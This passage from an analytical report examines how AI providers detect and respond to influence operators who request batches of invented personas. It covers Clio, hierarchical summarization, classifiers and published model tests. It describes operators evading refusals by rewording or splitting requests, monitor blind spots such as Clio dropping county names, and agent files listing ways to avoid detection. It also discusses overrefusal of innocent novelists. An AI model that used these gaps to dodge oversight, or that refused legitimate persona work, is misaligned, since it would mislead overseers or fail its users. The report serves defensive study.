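Usage studies can't be used to count operators either. Chatterji and colleagues excluded banned accounts, so their data omits the operators OpenAI had caught. Samples can also be too small. The early Signals data came from 100,000 messages a month, so if operators sent 20 of every million messages, each month's sample would contain about two of theirs.

### How many operators providers have caught

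OpenAI counts operations, each of which may involve a cluster of accounts. By October 2025, it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of all kinds, including hacking and scam networks. Six of the ten case studies in its June 2025 report involved influence work.

The 30 influence operations OpenAI has exposed allow a rough check on the invented base rate. If each used 29 accounts, as the Bangladeshi fake-news operation did on Claude, the total would be 870 accounts over two and a half years. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, so that is about 1.2 accounts per million users, well below the 20 per million in the example. With that base rate and the other figures unchanged, the final chance would be about 17%.

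The true base rate could be much higher, because OpenAI has not caught every operator and may not disclose every one it catches. The rate could also vary by country or rise before an election, so one figure for all users might be wrong for most of them.

Anthropic's published totals for all banned accounts are much larger. The company reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (July 2026 update). These totals cover breaches of any of the company's rules, including its limits on where people may use Claude. Anthropic doesn't break the totals down by reason, so they can't show how many of the banned users ran influence operations.

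We also can't tell from successful appeals how often Anthropic bans innocent users. In the first half of 2026 it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. But there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, and the users who didn't appeal may have been guilty or just opened another account.

### What nobody has published

A provider could try to measure each quantity in the worked example, but no provider has published the real values. The closest public figures measure something else.

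| Quantity | Invented value | Nearest public figure |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts running influence operations | 20 per million | 30 operations exposed by OpenAI, with no total for accounts |
| Other accounts making bulk persona requests | 5,000 per million | Shares of use for fiction and role-play |
| Operators who make such a request | 40% | 2 of 27 published cases |
| Flagged users who also want platform-ready bios and help managing accounts | 50% of operators, 1% of others | None |
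| Those users who also want partisan posts | 80% of operators, 2% of others | None |
| Accounts with all these features that don't belong to operators | 24% | Anthropic's reversed bans, for all violations together |

The number of innocent requests should be the easiest to estimate. If 0.5% of accounts make a bulk persona request, a random sample of 10,000 accounts would contain about 50 that do. If operators hold 20 accounts per million, the same sample would probably contain none of theirs. A provider would have to examine a million accounts to find about 20, and it would still have to recognise them.

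## How providers detect the pattern and how they respond

If influence operators hold only about 20 of every million accounts, a provider can't find them by having people read conversations. Software has to do most of the screening and pass a small number of accounts to a person. What the software can detect about a batch of invented people depends on how much text it processes at once.

| What the provider examines | What it can show | What it can miss |
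|---|---|---|
| One exchange | The profile fields, the number of people and any stated purpose | The user's next request |
| One conversation | Whether scenes, code or political posts follow the list | The user's other conversations |
| One account's history | Personas from one week turning up in posts a month later | Work on other accounts or with other companies |
| Many accounts | Several users sending similar requests | One operator among hundreds of novelists |
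| Public posts | Invented people whom someone presents as real | Unused personas, private messages and heavily edited text |

### One exchange

The cheapest check is a classifier, a model that scores a prompt or an answer for likely harm. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys how websites police their users' posts. Large sites usually can't afford to run a big language model on every post, so a small, fast model checks everything and a bigger one handles the unclear cases. AI providers have much the same problem with prompts.

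A classifier should catch a user who says that forty invented residents will post in local groups and must not be linked to one another. Without such evidence of how the characters will be used, it has little to go on except names, jobs and portraits, which can mislead it. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found in *Clio* that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged conversations about résumés, profile pictures and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The researchers suspected that résumés were flagged because they contain so much personal information. A list of forty invented residents with ages and home towns looks like personal information too.

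The classifiers also missed conversations, flagging only 31% of one group about unrestricted fictional role-play on sensitive themes. Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as the correct answers, so some of these apparent mistakes may have been Claude's rather than the classifiers'. Kath and colleagues cite research in which GPT-3.5 and another model with safety training labelled too many posts as abusive, while two models without it labelled too few. Those models are old, but changing classifiers could still change how many novelists a provider flags.

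### One user's history

When Claude began operating computers in October 2024, Anthropic needed to detect harm that no single exchange would reveal. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. A single click doesn't show whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which produces fake clicks to cheat advertisers.

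Hierarchical summarization works in two stages. First, a model reads one exchange, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and reduces it to a few hundred. This summary covers what the user seems to want, any effects outside the conversation, and details such as the language used. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on what the user has been doing and what harm it might cause. The report cites particular exchanges and includes a harm rating, which helps determine whether a person should review the account. Reviewers read the report first, then the cited exchanges and a random sample of prompts.

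Anthropic's staff judged 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough for deciding whether an exchange was harmful, and 98% complete enough. These figures include summaries with minor faults, and they come from computer use rather than requests for fiction. Sumers and colleagues give no percentage for the reports on whole accounts, which are harder to check because they involve more interpretation, but say the reports proved highly reliable in practice.

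An account report is useful for judging persona requests because it includes what the user asks for next. Suppose a user asks for forty fictional residents on Monday and portraits of them on Tuesday, then on Friday pastes in real comments about a data center and asks for a reply from each resident. A classifier might pass all three requests, but a report covering the whole week should show how they are connected. A report can also clear a user, for instance one who spends the next three weeks writing chapters about the residents.

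The report can cover only what the provider receives. People whom an operator invents elsewhere, or through scattered requests, leave no visible batch.

### Many users at once

Hierarchical summarization normally follows one user, while Clio looks for patterns across many. Anthropic built it to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. It works in four steps:

1. Claude answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wants done, in no more than two sentences. It leaves out names and other identifying details.
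2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, and a standard algorithm called k-means groups the answers whose embeddings are closest together.
3. Claude reads 50 answers from each group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then gives the group a title and a short description.
4. Claude arranges the groups, or clusters, under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with "writing" and work down to something like dark comedy.

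Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations of ordinary length would cost $48.81. At that price, a provider could process one conversation from each of a million accounts for about $490. Recognising the 20 operators among those accounts would be harder.

Clio is most useful when several accounts do the same thing. Because it groups requests by meaning, it can detect this even when the wording differs. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search keywords on a single topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but they stood out as a group, and investigators found that the accounts were working together.

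Several accounts asking for fictional residents of one county might stand out in the same way, but the published instructions for the first step tell Claude to leave out proper nouns. The summaries would therefore omit the county's name, and the requests could be grouped with those of novelists and game designers in a large cluster about fictional characters. An authorised investigator would have to open the conversations to see that they all named the same place. A lone operator would be even harder to find. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for rare behaviour and can't determine what a user intends.

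#### What the accuracy figures mean

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 conversations they had generated in 15 languages. It assigned 94% of them to the right broad topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about harmful or unethical subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the test conversations and the sorting.

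These percentages measure how accurately Clio sorts requests by topic. Clio could correctly put both a novelist's request and a sockpuppet operator's under "creating fictional people" without distinguishing between them.

The descriptions can also make a cluster sound worse than it is. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that they sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions slightly favour descriptions that make harmful behaviour clear. A cluster of 200 novelists and two sockpuppet operators could therefore get a title about fake identities. The appendix also warns against questions that force Claude to find a problem in every conversation. If an analyst asked what deception each set of personas might serve, Claude would probably suggest one for the novelists too. A safer question would be whether the user has said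 that anyone will believe the personas are real, with "no evidence" allowed as an answer.

### What Clio hides, and from whom

When used for research, Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. Anthropic hasn't published the minimums, but its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that each finding must represent "a meaningful diversity of users". Claude then removes any cluster whose description contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated check found private information in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

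These rules would hide a lone sockpuppet operator like any other user. But when Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it drops the minimums and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. According to Tamkin and colleagues, the company didn't take automated action based on Clio's clusters alone.

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and had let three outside research groups use it (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). Each group studied about 250,000 conversations but saw only cluster descriptions and counts. If a study reveals violations, Anthropic passes the grouped results to its safety staff. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the published data and failed. Still, Anthropic plans to raise the minimums substantially,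 which will make small operations even less likely to appear in research data.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that someone who planted conversations could sometimes extract private details from another person's conversation. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers about safeguards it was exploring, but it considers such an attack impractical, which the researchers dispute. They chose Clio partly because comparable systems at other companies lacked the documentation they needed for a test, so outsiders know less about how those companies watch for patterns.

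Anthropic has also extended the older methods. Sumers and colleagues were already adapting hierarchical summarization to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. After each influence case in its 2026 report, Anthropic used what it learned to improve detection, in several cases by building new checks for the operation's habits.

### From a flagged account to a public post

Anthropic used Clio, hierarchical summarization and classifiers together in the investigations that included the 2025 commercial operation with more than 100 personas. The company doesn't say which tool first detected that operation, so we can't tell whether the persona requests or the stream of decisions about likes and comments led to its discovery.

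Providers sometimes get their first clue from outside. Anthropic traces two of the nine influence cases in its 2026 report to tips. Researchers who track the Wagner Group pointed Anthropic to the operator in the Central African Republic, and a warning from OpenAI about someone who had returned to OpenAI's service led to the Kenyan tweets.

An investigator can then search public sources for the model's output. Anthropic found exact copies of Claude's text in a post on Sputnik Africa's X account and in a Moldovan channel's Telegram post, which had about 2,000 views, but found no others. Slightly different versions of the headlines appeared at the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, so a search for identical text would have missed some of the spread. The Bangladeshi operation turned its text into audio and video. Anthropic found similar videos but couldn't identify every channel that had carried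 the output.

For a persona batch, the investigator would probably search for unusual sentences from the bios, since these may lead straight to a profile, while a search for a common name will turn up real people. If several of the forty residents have accounts that present them as real people, the provider has evidence that the request alone did not supply. A match in a serialised novel or a game's publicity would instead support an innocent explanation. Finding nothing proves little, because the user may not have opened the accounts yet.

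### Choosing a response

A model that receives a bulk persona request can answer it, answer part of it, ask what it is for or refuse. Separately, the provider can flag the account for closer review or ban it. The two decisions don't have to match, so a model can write forty fictional neighbours for a novelist without lecturing them while the provider keeps a record of the request.

Answering a plain request gives an operator little that they couldn't get from Faker or NVIDIA's free collections, and it lets the provider see what the operator asks for next. But the operator may take the next request to another company, and then the provider has helped them and learned almost nothing.

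In the earlier invented example, a provider that refused every batch would turn away 5,000 innocent accounts to stop eight operators. Refusals might delay a novelist by only a few minutes, but they could bias a survey researcher's sample. If a model wrote every moderate persona but refused a third of the extremists, the sample would look more moderate than the population, and the researcher might not notice.

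Operators who meet a refusal may change the request. After Claude refused to name real people as militants, the operator in the Central African Republic attributed the story to anonymous sources instead. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the document describing the model's abilities and safety tests, also notes a tendency towards over-elaborate refusals, which can be tiresome. A novelist who triggers a false alarm is better served by one sentence on what the model won't do and an offer to do the rest.

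A partial answer works when the troubling part of a request can be separated from the rest. The start-up that wants 200 neighbours for its demonstration app might also ask for a launch announcement that calls them its first members. A model could write the profiles, label them as samples and decline the announcement. The start-up could delete the labels, but only knowingly. Partial answers make less sense once a user has said that the profiles are for fake Facebook accounts, because the profiles then contribute to the deception as much as any other part of the request.

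A ban needs the strongest evidence because it also cuts off any innocent work the user was doing. It may stop an operation only temporarily. Anthropic expected the people behind the Bangladeshi operation, which had already used 29 accounts, to try again with new ones, so besides closing the accounts, it shared identifying details with other companies.

### Asking what the people are for

A provider learns little by asking about purpose, because an operator can answer "a novel" as easily as a novelist can. If 19 in 20 operators would give a plausible false answer, hearing one should barely change the provider's estimate of how likely the user is to be running a sockpuppet network. Asking may also prompt the operator to be more careful.

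Some operators disclose what they are doing without being asked. The Bangladeshi program had the file name "fake_news_3.py", and its user wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". A direct question might catch a few people like this, but it might also make them stop volunteering this information.

The question also burdens honest users. Some will find it intrusive, and a program can't answer it. A researcher's script that expects 30 profiles in JSON may fail if it receives a question instead.

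Asking why the user wants the forty residents would achieve little. A model would give much the same response to a novelist, a studio, a tester or a pollster, so the question would change the outcome only if a sockpuppet operator admitted their purpose. Asking is more useful when the answer would improve the work. For example, a model might ask whether the people will appear in a book, an app or a questionnaire so that it can tailor the profiles.

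A user's stated purpose also gives the provider something to compare with later requests. If a user says the fictional residents are for a novel and then has them answer real Facebook comments, the provider has reason to question that purpose.

### The choice for the forty residents

The table applies these options to the request for forty residents of one county. The responses are judgements rather than any company's rules.

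| What the user adds | What the model could do | What the provider could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Answer | Nothing beyond routine monitoring |
| Marriages, feuds and secrets | Answer | Nothing beyond routine monitoring |
| Usernames and a month of posts for an unreleased app | Answer, with the profiles labelled as samples | Nothing beyond routine monitoring |
| The same opinion about a real data center for all forty | Answer, or ask whether it is for a debate, a story or a test | Look at later requests |
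| Code to run forty accounts on a real social media site | Decline the code unless the context shows an authorised test | Flag the account |
| A plan to post as the residents in local groups | Refuse the whole request | Flag the account for prompt review |
| The same plan, with matching profiles already posting in public | Refuse | Ban after a person checks the evidence |

The fourth row is the hardest to judge. Forty fictional people who share one view of a real local dispute would be useful to a campaign, but teachers and software developers sometimes need one-sided examples too. Writing these examples does limited harm if the user never gets help posting them. A reviewer might reasonably look sooner if the county votes next week.

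A model usually has access to only the current conversation, so it may fulfill a request that the account's history would justify refusing. The provider can make up for this by acting on the account afterwards, but that may be too late, because the user keeps any finished profiles even if the account is closed.

### How models behave in tests

Anthropic has published test results for Claude's handling of election requests and influence operations, but none for plain requests for a batch of invented people. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes 600 test prompts, half of them harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time.

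The models did less well in longer simulated conversations that copied the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90% of the time. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but one would expect lower scores when an operator can start with ordinary requests and introduce the deception several messages later.

The perfect score on 300 legitimate prompts is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often Claude refuses novelists or pollsters, because those prompts were about elections and Anthropic had already sorted them into harmful and legitimate. The request for forty residents fits neither group until the user says more. A fairer test would open many conversations with that same request, then continue some with work on a novel, others with a questionnaire and the rest with a sockpuppet campaign. Testers could then count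 how many honest users the model refused and measure how early it detected the campaigns.

#### Running a campaign without help

Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign from start to finish. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, describes two scenarios with 70 success criteria. The campaigns ran on simulated social media, where moderators interfered with them.

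The normal version of Mythos Preview refused both scenarios from the start. Anthropic also tested a "helpful-only" version, with reduced safety training, to measure what the model could do if it did not refuse. *Section 8*, from the same online summary, gives that version's scores alongside those of the older Opus 4.6.

| Scenario | Mythos Preview, helpful-only | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Discouraging people from voting | 59.5% | 54.4% |
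| Increasing political division within a country | 42.1% | 33.7% |

Mythos Preview met just over half the criteria on average, but that is far short of being able to run half a campaign. Anthropic concluded that the model still needed a person to direct most steps. It was weak at managing personas and networks of accounts, which is most of the work in a large sockpuppet operation.

The refusals are less impressive than they sound because the tasks openly broke Anthropic's rules. A real operator might ask for one harmless-looking piece at a time, as in the longer conversations where Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 sometimes failed.

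Later models gave similar results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the helpful-only version was still well short of the capability an autonomous operation would require, and that the normal version still refused. The card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions on claude.ai improved the model's handling of harmful requests in short and long conversations. A provider can add such instructions to its chatbot without retraining the model, so a test of the model alone may understate how well the chatbot handles harmful requests.

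### Agents that invent people as they go

AI agents, software in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision, could make large influence campaigns cheaper to run. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether those campaigns change public opinion.

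AI agents will probably make bulk persona requests rarer. A person who runs forty accounts wants a list of personas to work from, but an agent can invent each one as needed, such as a nurse for a thread about hospitals or a farmer for one about water. A provider that searched for lists of people would then find nothing, as in the Reddit experiment.

An agent that reuses a fictional person in later sessions needs a stored record of that person. Anthropic reports that influence operators increasingly keep their instructions in files that a model rereads each session. The People's Mojahedin operation had a shared agent whose files held banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection, so it could keep producing content without a person directing every session. A provider whose model runs such an agent may receive these files hundreds of times. Rules for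 keeping fake accounts undetected are far better evidence of an operation than a request for forty names and ages.

The provider may also see what the agent does, because an agent that controls a browser has to read the sign-up page. By contrast, a chatbot that writes a bio doesn't have access to the website where the bio is posted. When Claude began operating computers, Anthropic expected people to misuse it to create social media accounts and built classifiers and instructions to prevent this.

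When agents run on a provider's model, bulk requests for fictional people may become rarer while the remaining evidence becomes more detailed. The provider sees neither if the agents run on an operator's own computers.

This change will probably be gradual. Anthropic's models were still poor at managing networks of personas in the 2026 tests, so human operators probably still do much of the planning, and some will keep asking for lists of fictional people.

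Agents also produce much more text to check. In the version Sumers and colleagues describe, an account report covers hundreds of exchanges, a number a busy agent could exceed in a day. A provider would have to read a sample, write reports more often or add another layer of summaries, and each layer may lose details such as a county's name. Agents doing legitimate work will add to the volume, including those that test apps by posing as invented users or audit what a social media site shows to different voters.
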